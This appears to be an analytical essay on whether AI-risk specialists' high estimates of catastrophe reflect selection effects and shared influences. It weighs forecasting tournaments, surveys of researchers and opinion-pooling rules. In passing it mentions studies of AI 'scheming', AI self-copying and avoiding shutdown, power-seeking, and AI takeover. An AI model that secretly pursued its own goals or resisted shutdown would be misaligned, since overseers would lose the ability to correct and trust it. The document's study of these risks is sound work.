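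Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at MIRI, thought selection effects were real but minor. In his view, people might have put more effort into arguing against AI risk than for it, though much of that effort was shallow, such as trying to win an argument at work or write a newspaper column. He thought effective altruists and rationalists were much more inclined than apologists to look for flaws in their own arguments. He also thought the debate was old enough that a tenfold difference in effort between the sides would matter less, since it affects the thousandth argument much less than the tenth. He said every widespread claim faces some selection, and the usual remedy is to spend a few more minutes looking for the other side's arguments and then judge them.

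This answer is convincing if the missing arguments are short, but less so if they would take years to develop, as Sempere's colleague suggested. For example, a detailed study of how armies, hospitals and power companies would resist a hostile AI system might lower the estimates a lot, but a reader can't find that study online if nobody has written it.

Sempere said that MIRI paid Bensinger to communicate its research, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to say he was wrong. Bensinger pointed to a long list of reasons to be less worried that he had published. He also said that MIRI began as an organisation for speeding up AI, and that Yudkowsky, its founder, became alarmed only after questioning his own assumption that AI would go well. The institute's first big donor, Peter Thiel, had liked its optimism and stopped giving within a few years because he found it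 too gloomy. If this is right, Yudkowsky didn't adopt his view to please donors or because he was already afraid. But this history is weaker evidence about people who joined later because they had read Yudkowsky.

Another commenter thought that one hopeful list was weak evidence of balance given everything MIRI had written about the danger. Bensinger warned that this reasoning could trap an organisation. If it publishes mostly arguments for danger, critics say it is hiding the other side, and if it publishes equal numbers for both sides, they conclude that it can't really believe the danger is high. He is right that counting arguments proves nothing, because most arguments would also favour one side if that side were correct. A critic needs to explain why the opposing arguments would be missing. Sempere's explanation didn't require anyone to hide them. Medieval scholars produced many proofs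 of God without a conspiracy, because most of the people who worked on the question believed in God.

Bensinger then considered the incentives of different groups. AI researchers have financial and social reasons to deny that their work is dangerous, and other academics have reasons to ignore the subject because it is hard to publish on. Journalists like alarming stories but also want to sound respectable. He thought that intellectuals' incentives, on the whole, probably tilted against taking AI risk seriously. But he also said effective altruists in 2023 had incentives to hold "medium-sized" probabilities, high enough to match the concerns of major funders but lower than MIRI's. This partly supports Sempere, because if a community rewards a certain range of estimates, finding many members in that range is weak evidence that the range is right. However, the pressure Bensinger described could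 hold some estimates down as well as push others up.

Finally, Bensinger objected to Sempere's claim that probabilities of 70% or more were "probably just incorrect", arguing that to be sure of that, Sempere would have to be confident that nobody had evidence he lacked. The objection is fair because one-sided argument is a reason to trust a high estimate less, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. Sempere said that experiments or a mathematical proof would still change his mind, but that fuzzy arguments would sway him much less.

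Specialists can offer experiments, but the same small group often runs and interprets them. Transformer quotes researchers who worry about studies of "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals. They compare these studies to ape-language research of about 50 years ago, in which researchers' hopes influenced what they saw. Outside checks would help, but Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. The sample is small and only Navaie coded it, but independent checking is unlikely to be common. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations or remaining risks.

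### Shared funders, friends and reading

Much of the money for AI safety research outside AI companies comes from a few donors with ties to effective altruism. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient. Many of the field's members live in London or the Bay Area, and they often share offices, friends and romantic partners. Close contact helps them work quickly, but it also means one person's mistake can spread to many others before anyone outside the group sees it.

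The field's publishing habits add to this problem. In *Epistemics part 1 introduction*, the philosopher David Thorstad notes that effective altruists often spread their work through blog posts, forums, podcasts and foundation reports. Academic journals, by contrast, send papers to independent experts who review them anonymously. Specialists say journals and conferences are too slow and reviewing in computer science is often poor, with overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT. These flaws are a reason to want better outside criticism, but they don't make criticism from friends independent.

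*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined co-authorship in 6,442 conference papers on AI safety or AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as biased systems. Among researchers with at least two papers, 73.5% of the collaborations involving a safety researcher were with another safety researcher, significantly more than in random versions of the co-authorship network. However, people in most fields write mainly with close colleagues, and 51% of these researchers had used terms from both fields in their papers. The study also counted work on making AI systems robust as safety research, so many of its safety researchers probably don't specialise in catastrophic risk.

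In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise the study of existential risk more broadly. Most of its researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the Bay Area, and much of its money comes from billionaires and millionaires. Its best-known texts assume that humanity should aim for a vast, technologically advanced future, a view Cremer and Kemp think is rare. They accept that being unrepresentative doesn't make a view false. Unusual values can still affect a specialist's estimate by changing what qualifies as an existential catastrophe. On one influential definition, a peaceful society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe. A specialist who used that definition would give a higher estimate than one who counted only extinction.

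Cremer and Kemp's point about speculation bears more directly on the estimates. Researchers who look for a single hazard that could kill everyone will favour hazards with little evidence about them, because it is easier to tell a complete story about those. There is much more data on climate change than on advanced AI, so it is harder to invent a way for climate change to kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp conclude that judgments about such speculative risks will partly reflect researchers' own preferences and imaginations.

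In his series "Exaggerating the risks", which he summarises in *Blog update*, Thorstad argues that the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of existential risk from climate change lacks support, then turns to a well-known report on power-seeking AI. Climate change is a useful test because climate scientists outside existential risk research can check the field's claims. If the field exaggerates that risk, it may also exaggerate risks that outsiders can't check. But Cremer and Kemp think the same field takes climate change too lightly. These critics all consider the field's methods weak, but they disagree about whether it overstates or understates climate risk.

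Dissent can also harm the people who voice it. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that she and her co-author had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over an earlier version of their paper, including over whether to publish it and whether funders would turn against them. If others expect the same treatment, some criticism will never appear. Someone who recommends grants replied that well-argued criticism of orthodoxy would count strongly in an applicant's favour. Both may be telling the truth, because a junior researcher may not dare to write criticism that a funder would welcome.

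None of this shows that shared influences raise the estimates. Participants in the 2022 tournament received a list of seven earlier forecasts and surveys of AI risk, four of which gave a figure of 5%. One participant, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had treated 10% as the alarmist answer and didn't want to go above it. If so, shared reading would have held their estimates down. Correlated errors in either direction mean that many specialists, like many poll respondents, may count as only a few independent judges.

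### The comparison with philosophers of religion

Most philosophers of religion believe in God, unlike most philosophers, and Lewis attributes the difference partly to self-selection. One critic of the 2021 survey suggested that citing it to show what AI researchers think would be like citing philosophers of religion to show that most philosophers are theists.

The comparison is useful because philosophers who don't specialize in religion usually know the main arguments for God's existence. If long study showed that those arguments were sound, we would expect the specialists to have persuaded more of their colleagues. Their failure to do so suggests that selection explains much of the gap.

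Many philosophers of religion believed in God long before they studied the arguments, often since childhood. Few AI risk specialists can have grown up believing that AI would destroy humanity, and Yudkowsky started with the opposite view, so reading the arguments probably did more to produce their belief. Selection can still occur after people read the arguments, because those who find them convincing are the ones who stay in the field.

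AI researchers also seem less hostile to the specialists' conclusion than most philosophers are to theism. Even if the true share in the 2022 survey was 32% rather than 48%, a large minority gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. AI specialists can also learn from how new AI systems behave, whereas philosophers of religion rarely get new evidence of that kind. So the discount for selection should probably be smaller for AI specialists than for philosophers of religion, but it shouldn't be zero.

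### Replies on behalf of the specialists

Every field attracts people who think its subject is important, but this is more of a concern for estimates of AI risk than for counts of cancer deaths. Doctors record cancer deaths, so researchers' enthusiasm doesn't change the figure. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophe, and the belief that draws people into the field is close to the belief that surveys then ask them about.

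The reply has some merit, though, because a person doesn't need a high estimate to think AI risk is worth a career. Someone who cares about future generations might think a 1% chance of extinction was reason enough. If every reader in the model with an estimate above 1% were equally likely to become a specialist, specialists' estimates would centre on about 3%. Actual specialists' estimates are far higher, so either selection is much stronger than this, or readers as a whole are more worried than those in the model, or specialists' estimates rise after they enter the field.

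Another reply is that AI companies' incentives work in the opposite direction. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee said researchers avoid projects they don't expect the company to let them publish. People who think the danger is extreme may also refuse to work for an AI company, or resign as Coxon did, leaving less worried colleagues behind. But companies can also use warnings to present themselves as responsible developers of a dangerous technology.

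These pressures probably make the companies' published research less alarming than their researchers' private views. The pressures are weaker at non-profit organisations, where jobs may depend on donors who are worried about AI. Most specialists probably didn't enter the field for money, since people with their skills could usually earn more building AI. But once someone has a job reducing AI risk, they could lose the job and some of their friends if they decided that the risk is tiny. Company incentives are therefore a reason to make a smaller correction for selection, but not to drop the correction altogether.

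Specialists can also correctly say that where a belief came from doesn't show that it is false. A doctor who reports torn ligaments too readily may still be right about a particular knee, though the patient learns less from the report. A patient who could read the scan would need the doctor's opinion less. Similarly, someone who has studied the arguments about AI can judge them directly, and evidence about who enters the field doesn't refute any of them. But that person's judgment is also noisy, and may rest on arguments that come mostly from one side.

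Some people have already adjusted their estimates for these effects. One reader told Sempere that similar worries had helped lower their estimate to about 5%, below the estimate they had reached from the arguments alone. Applying the model to that 5% would correct for selection twice.

### Whose judgment the correction favours

In the model, the correction moves the specialists' estimate towards the average of everyone who has assessed the arguments, including those who were unconvinced and left. If those people's estimates centred on 10% instead of 1%, and half the variance reflected insight, specialists at 28% would come down to about 17%. The calculation doesn't use the public's estimate, so the result would be the same whether that estimate was 15% or 1 in 30 million.

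People who have never encountered the arguments haven't rejected them, so their answers can't replace the missing opinions of doubters who left the field. Such doubters might include a neuroscientist who read *Superintelligence* and was unconvinced, or an engineer who went to two meetups and never came back. Because nobody has a list of these people, the closest substitute is to recruit people who have no stake in the field, pay them to study the arguments on both sides, and ask what they think.

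## What informed outsiders conclude about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament came close to testing what informed outsiders conclude about AI risk. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to study threats to humanity, argue about them and estimate their probability. Most of the superforecasters were outsiders. Only 11% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on causes related to existential risk, compared with 44% of the experts, and few of the superforecasters had ties to effective altruism.

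### The 2022 tournament

The experts included 32 AI specialists, 15 people who studied long-run risks in general, 12 specialists each in biological and nuclear threats, and nine in climate. From June to October, everyone went through four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so each side had to deal with the other's arguments. In the fourth, participants read another team's forecasts and reasoning.

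In 2022 the tournament's organisers could not reward participants for being right about 2100, because nobody could check those forecasts yet. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 post by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, participants could instead earn money for arguments that persuaded others, for correct forecasts of nearer-term events such as a small pandemic, and for guessing what other participants would say. The last method, called reciprocal scoring, assumes that people trying to predict a careful group's answer will look for the evidence the group would find convincing. It works less well if everyone expects everyone else to give a cautious figure, because participants can then earn money by guessing that figure whether or not the evidence supports it.

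For the tournament, a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. A summary that the researcher Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute gives these medians:

| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

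The AI experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Both figures are far below the 25% median from the 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, although that question was broader.

Unlike the public, the superforecasters thought AI more likely than nuclear war to cause human extinction. They put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.074%, about a fifth of their figure for AI, though they thought nuclear war more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity (4%). They agreed with the specialists about which threat is most likely to end humanity, which is the question pollsters usually ask, but disagreed about the size of the risk. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

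The medians also don't show how much the superforecasters disagreed. Among those who gave a nonzero probability, the highest estimate for extinction by AI was about 100 billion times the lowest. Someone who defers to "the superforecasters" is therefore adopting the median of widely scattered estimates.

### Why four months of argument changed so little

The organisers hoped the two sides would persuade each other, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They say this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when the outcome won't be known soon enough to prove them wrong.

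They found some support for this. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. The second finding supports the worry that specialists who use Beckstead's method will expect too much agreement.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, gave a less flattering explanation, which Alexander quotes. The tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers told participants to focus on at least 15, so nobody could spend long on AI. McCluskey noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, like earlier waves of excitement about AI, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main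 success was with someone who was mystified by how an AI could understand causality. He pointed that person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causes.

McCluskey guessed that disagreement about how powerful AI would become this century explained about half of the gap. To test a similar idea after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by AI then rose from 0.38% to 1%. That is still a third of the AI experts' 3%, which would presumably also have risen under the same assumption. Doubts about whether AGI will arrive therefore explain part of the gap, but many superforecasters believed that AGI could arrive without causing human extinction.

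The experts also dropped out at a much higher rate than the superforecasters, 51% compared with 19%. The experts who stayed for months of unusual work may have been more committed to the subject than those who left, which could have made their median estimate higher than that of all the experts who signed up.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and AI as the only subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts. The project found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded it, and through the wider effective altruism community. Both groups spent eight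 weeks reading, forecasting, and talking online and in video calls.

| Median probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Even the small fall among the concerned wasn't all due to the sceptics' arguments. Six of the 11 lowered their estimates, and three of those six said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

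The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so unfamiliarity with the arguments probably doesn't explain the result. The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

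They disagreed about what would follow. Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main disagreements: how long AI would take to far exceed human abilities in every relevant area, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond.

A few differences of this kind can produce a huge gap. As an illustration, suppose both sides give powerful AI a 90% chance, and that a catastrophe then requires three more things: systems with dangerous goals, a society that fails to stop them, and systems capable of killing nearly everyone. Someone who gives each of these a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets:

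0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 19%

Someone who gives each step an 11% chance gets about 0.12%. The two people differ by a factor of five or six on each step, which is an ordinary disagreement about politics or technology, but their conclusions differ by a factor of about 160.

The project also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical sceptic paired with a typical concerned participant, the answer would on average shrink the gap between their risk estimates only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Percentage points are an awkward measure of this change, because a sceptic who went from 0.1% to 1% would have raised their estimate tenfold while closing less than one point of the gap.

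For the most part, different evidence would persuade the two groups. The concerned participants wanted to know how alignment research would go, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and AI systems actually seeking power in harmful ways. Theoretical arguments did little to persuade the sceptics, who wanted to see the dangerous abilities demonstrated. Both groups would also learn a lot from finding out whether their own peers had changed their minds.

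The gap nearly closed when the question covered a longer period and more kinds of disaster. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The typical sceptic expected AI to surpass people at almost all mental work this century, but expected people to stay in charge for centuries afterwards.

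The project's definition of existential catastrophe also made low estimates easier to give. It required extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years. An AI takeover of the planet that kept billions of people alive and comfortable would not count, though many specialists would call it permanent disempowerment. The sceptics' 0.12% and the specialists' 25% are therefore estimates of different things.

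Several sceptics did not regard their own numbers as reassuring. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote.

### Estimates since then

Other forecasters with good reputations have given higher figures. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 6% in the summer of 2022 and 15% a year later, according to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, Nuño Sempere's forecasting group, gave an average 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. But both groups attract people who already follow debates about AI risk, which Alexander suggests as a reason for Metaculus's high figures. Their forecasts are therefore weaker evidence of what informed outsiders think than forecasts from people recruited for their general forecasting skill.

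The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures come from the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, which defined catastrophe as the tournament did. The experts' medians for 2100 were 2% with slow AI progress and 10% with rapid progress. Both are below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022, but LEAP's panel is broader, so the difference doesn't mean experts have become less worried. Even with rapid progress, the LEAP experts' median for 2030 was only 1%. But in that scenario the typical expert attributed about two thirds of all the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI.

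The institute's published highlights give medians on this question only for the experts, so they don't show whether superforecasters have raised their 2022 figures. They do show that few superforecasters can still be calm about AI merely because they think it is hype, which was one explanation for those figures. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, while the experts gave 9%. By the spring of 2026, both groups gave an 80% chance that most of LEAP's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The superforecasters' median date was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'.

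### What AI researchers say

AI researchers are informed in a different way, because they know how the technology works but many have never studied the arguments about extinction. They also chose to build AI rather than worry about it.

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts. In October 2023 it questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, four times as many as the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The median probability of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%, or 10% in one version of the question. The mean was 16% in one version, so a minority must have given much higher figures.

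Only 15% of the researchers replied, which again raises the worry that those anxious about AI were more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* provides a partial check. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have answered out of a long-standing fear of AI. But because people like round numbers, two groups with somewhat different views could both have a median of exactly 5%. The check also doesn't show whether a researcher who writes 5% would give a far smaller figure in another format.

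A larger survey seems at first to contradict this one. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from summer 2024 and found that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as the one thing that most worried them about AI. The paper presents this as a corrective to the AI safety field's attention to long-term, speculative dangers, and as a sign that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology.

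But the question measured which concern was most prominent in researchers' minds. A researcher who gave AI a 5% chance of ending humanity could still worry most about criminals using it next year. The answers were also so varied that no worry dominated: malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Another 4% named problems of alignment and control, which the team counted separately from existential risk although specialists see the two as closely connected. The final responses amount to about 4% of the 99,516 people invited, a lower share than AI Impacts achieved. The survey does show that few AI researchers think of extinction first, so a specialist who describes the whole profession as terrified is wrong.

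O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction. They think it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. That is a fair objection to reading the median as a scientific finding. But the open question they used instead doesn't show whether researchers think extinction is a 5% risk or a fantasy.

The same survey found that AI researchers are much more positive about AI than the public. Of the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of British adults in a 2023 survey. Pew Research Center (2025) found an even wider gap in the United States, where 56% of the AI experts it surveyed, but only 17% of adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. It also found that 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned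 about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public.

The dispute has at least three sides. AI risk specialists think AI will be extremely powerful and could well destroy humanity. Most other AI experts also expect it to be powerful, but they expect it to do more good than harm and think disaster is less likely. The public expects less from the technology and is gloomier than the experts about its effects on ordinary life. A specialist who wants to move towards "everyone else" has to choose between these two groups. Moving towards the experts would make the specialist more hopeful about AI in general, while moving towards the public would mean less hope about nearly all of AI's effects, though perhaps not about extinction.

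### Whether learning the arguments raises concern

If specialists are worried because they know more, other people should become more worried as they learn. Consistent with this, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in AI and found that those least familiar with the ideas of AI safety were the least concerned. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the term, which refers to the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off.

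Selection could easily explain this link between knowledge and worry. About ten of the 111 respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship in Cambridge, and people learn terms like "instrumental convergence" by joining the community that uses them. The safety researchers strongly disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.6 on a five-point scale, while academics averaged 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. Including a few specialists would produce this link even if reading about AI safety had never changed anyone's mind.

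The AI Impacts survey gives less support to the idea that learning about the subject raises concern, since researchers who had hardly thought about it gave the same median as the whole sample. Field's respondents were less divided than the two camps in his analysis suggest. Of them, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

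A better approach is to ask the same people before and after they hear the case. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that did this at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both times.

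| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The average answer rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people stayed in the same range. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look larger than it was.

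The audience had chosen to attend a talk arguing that AI would kill everyone, and it was far from typical even before Soares spoke. Its initial median estimate was about ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023, although the Harvard question told people to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which should raise estimates. Beforehand, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who were given the same statement a year or two earlier.

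The study also can't show whether the argument or the speaker's skill changed people's estimates. No comparison group heard an equally skilled sceptic, people may have felt they should respond to the talk by showing more concern, and Soares helped to write up the results. Nobody checked whether the change lasted. It might not have, since people who had already heard a lot about AI risk did not arrive with significantly higher estimates than newcomers. If hearing the case usually raised estimates by ten points permanently, we would expect those people to have started higher. But they may also have heard the counterarguments, or the newcomers who came may have been unusually frightened. With 89 people, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

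To separate learning from selection, researchers have to randomly assign who hears the arguments. Field included a small test of this kind in his survey. Respondents rated nine statements about AI, read one of four passages chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Because readers didn't choose their passage, any reliable difference between the groups would come from what they read. But with about 28 people per passage, the test could detect only large effects, and a short extract covers very little of a debate that specialists have followed for years.

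A deliberative poll could give outsiders more information. Organisers recruit a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing papers, let them question experts from both sides over a weekend, and poll them before and after. For AI risk, a second random sample would have to answer the same questions without attending, since the effect of a week of alarming headlines could otherwise be mistaken for the effect of the briefing. A third poll six months later would show whether participants had learned something or had merely been impressed. If participants' estimates settled near 20%, self-selection could hardly be the main reason for the specialists' high figures, but if they settled near 0.1%, specialists would have much more trouble explaining why their own figures were so high.

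### Weak arguments or too little study

The superforecasters' estimates may be low because they studied the arguments and correctly found them weak, or because they spent too little time on the arguments and relied on rules that don't suit the question.

Lack of time is a plausible explanation for the tournament's results. Alexander doubted that even a smart person could absorb the subject in a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions. But lack of time doesn't explain the 2023 project well, because the sceptics there spent 80 hours on AI alone and understood the other side. Specialists could reply that they have spent thousands of hours, but if an argument convinces only people who devote years to it, it is hard to tell whether the argument persuaded them or they were already inclined to accept it.

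But the 2023 result has its own selection problem. The institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so anyone whom the arguments had already persuaded of a 5% risk would have fitted neither group. Studying 11 firm sceptics can show why such people stay sceptical, but it reveals much less about what a typical sensible person would conclude after 80 hours.

The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. Assuming slow change works well on many short-term questions but did badly on AI progress. Someone who distrusts all long theoretical arguments would reject the case for AI catastrophe whether or not it was sound, so their rejection is weak evidence against it.

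The concerned participants' starting point isn't obviously better. They reasoned that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. But people design AI systems, test them before release and decide how many to make, and those mammals had no such control over humans. There are also few cases, since the more intelligent species in the main examples is always ours. Each side picked a pattern from the past that made its conclusion look normal, and no record of forecasts shows which pattern suits AI.

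Before the tournament, Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He found no good excuse for ignoring the results, because the participants had sensible incentives and had done well on questions with clear past data. But the objections McCluskey reported struck him as the same poor ones he had heard many times. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, multiplying his odds by between one half and two thirds. Beckstead would say that he gave the forecasters' reasons too much weight and their conclusion too little, but trusting conclusions over reasons works best where experience has trained people's instincts, which it hasn't for extinction.

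The sceptics of 2023 said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities in real systems would change their minds, which offers a way to test the two explanations. The institute could show the same 22 people what AI systems have done since and ask again. Sceptics who had been waiting for evidence should by now have moved much further than from 0.10% to 0.12%, unless they have specific reasons to think that what they have seen is harmless. If they haven't moved and can't give such reasons, their low estimates probably come more from a general expectation that the world won't end than from any weakness they found in the arguments.

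## How far specialist estimates should move

A specialist who accepts that other people's opinions matter still has to decide how much weight to give them. Let w be the share of the weight that goes to the lay view, from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (adopt it). One way to combine the two estimates is to average the probabilities:

new estimate = (1 − w) × specialist's estimate + w × lay estimate

The other is to average the log-odds and convert the result back into a probability:

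new log-odds = (1 − w) × specialist's log-odds + w × lay log-odds

Two estimates can be combined by averaging their probabilities (linear pooling) or their log-odds (geometric or logarithmic pooling). The two methods give similar answers when the estimates are close, but not when one is very small. If a specialist at 20% gives equal weight to someone at 1%, averaging probabilities gives 10.5% and averaging log-odds gives 4.8%.

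### When each kind of average is right

Averaging probabilities is exactly right when one of several cases holds and you don't know which. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of a claim about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the claim has a 30% chance of being true of one city and an 80% chance of being true of the other, and the speaker is equally likely to mean either, the probability that the claim is true is 55%. Averaging would also be right for a specialist who thinks that either specialists or the public have judged the risk well, that the other group's opinion then adds nothing, and that there is no way to tell which group judged it well.

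Averaging log-odds is easiest to defend when everyone has the same information but interprets it differently. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain that this method gives the same result whether people combine their opinions before or after learning something new. Suppose the specialist at 20% and the lay person at 1% both learn of an accident that was three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. With equal weights, averaging log-odds gives 13% in either order. Averaging probabilities gives 26% if they combine their opinions first and 23% if they update on the accident first.

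Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, doubt that this is a serious fault. They imagine two equally expert racegoers who disagree about whether a horse won yesterday. When the newspaper reports that it did, the one who thought it had won deserves more weight from then on. If the weights change in proportion to how probable each person had found the news, averaging their probabilities before updating on the news gives the same answer as averaging them afterward. By that rule, someone who gave AI experts and superforecasters equal weight before the 2022 tournament would now give the experts about 72% of the weight, counting the four AI results as one.

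Logarithmic pooling, unlike linear pooling, also takes experts seriously when they give a low probability, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) puts it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Average probabilities, not log odds* illustrated this with a lottery in which nine people put your chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at 1 in 10. Averaging the probabilities gives about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain, while averaging the log-odds gives about 1 in 20 million.

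Another commenter replied with a case in which the outlier is right. Ten people estimate your chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine go by the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth has looked up the sequence and found that every known variant of the COVID-19 virus contains it, and says 1 in 10. The numbers are the same as in the lottery, so no formula based on them alone can distinguish the two cases. Specialists and their critics disagree about whether the specialists are like the person who looked up the sequence or the one who misunderstands lotteries.

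The post favours averaging probabilities, partly because one unreliable source can move an average of log-odds arbitrarily far by giving a tiny enough probability. Averaging log-odds can also produce figures for extinction and for permanent disempowerment without extinction that don't add up to the figure for either outcome happening. Commenters replied that averaging log-odds had done better on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. But those questions have known answers and the forecasts came mostly from practised forecasters, so the low figures there are more trustworthy than those in a poll.

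Some of the best arguments for averaging probabilities don't apply to a specialist's private estimate. Elkin and Pettigrew describe three people who guess the weight of a prize marrow as 100, 94 and 93 kilograms, when it weighs 91. Their average guess has a squared error of about 22, while the individual guesses have squared errors that average about 31. Whenever guesses differ, the average has a lower squared error than a guess picked at random would have on average. That is useful to an official who can't tell which expert to believe, but a specialist isn't choosing at random. Elkin and Pettigrew also show that linear pooling, which takes a weighted average, is the only method that never gives a group an estimate that every member expects to be less accurate than some alternative. They add that this matters little to one person deciding how to respond to a disagreement.

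Neither average is right when two people have separate evidence. Dietrich and List point out that if several climate experts each reach 90% from evidence the others haven't seen, their combined estimate should be above 90%. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (*Updating on the Credences of Others*, 2016) and Pettigrew and Weisberg (*Jeffrey Pooling*, 2025) therefore recommend multiplying odds instead of averaging. If you are at 40% and a newspaper columnist is at 80%, multiplying the odds gives 73%, whereas averaging the percentages gives 60%. Tammet and colleagues show how to correct this rule so that it counts a shared starting point only once.

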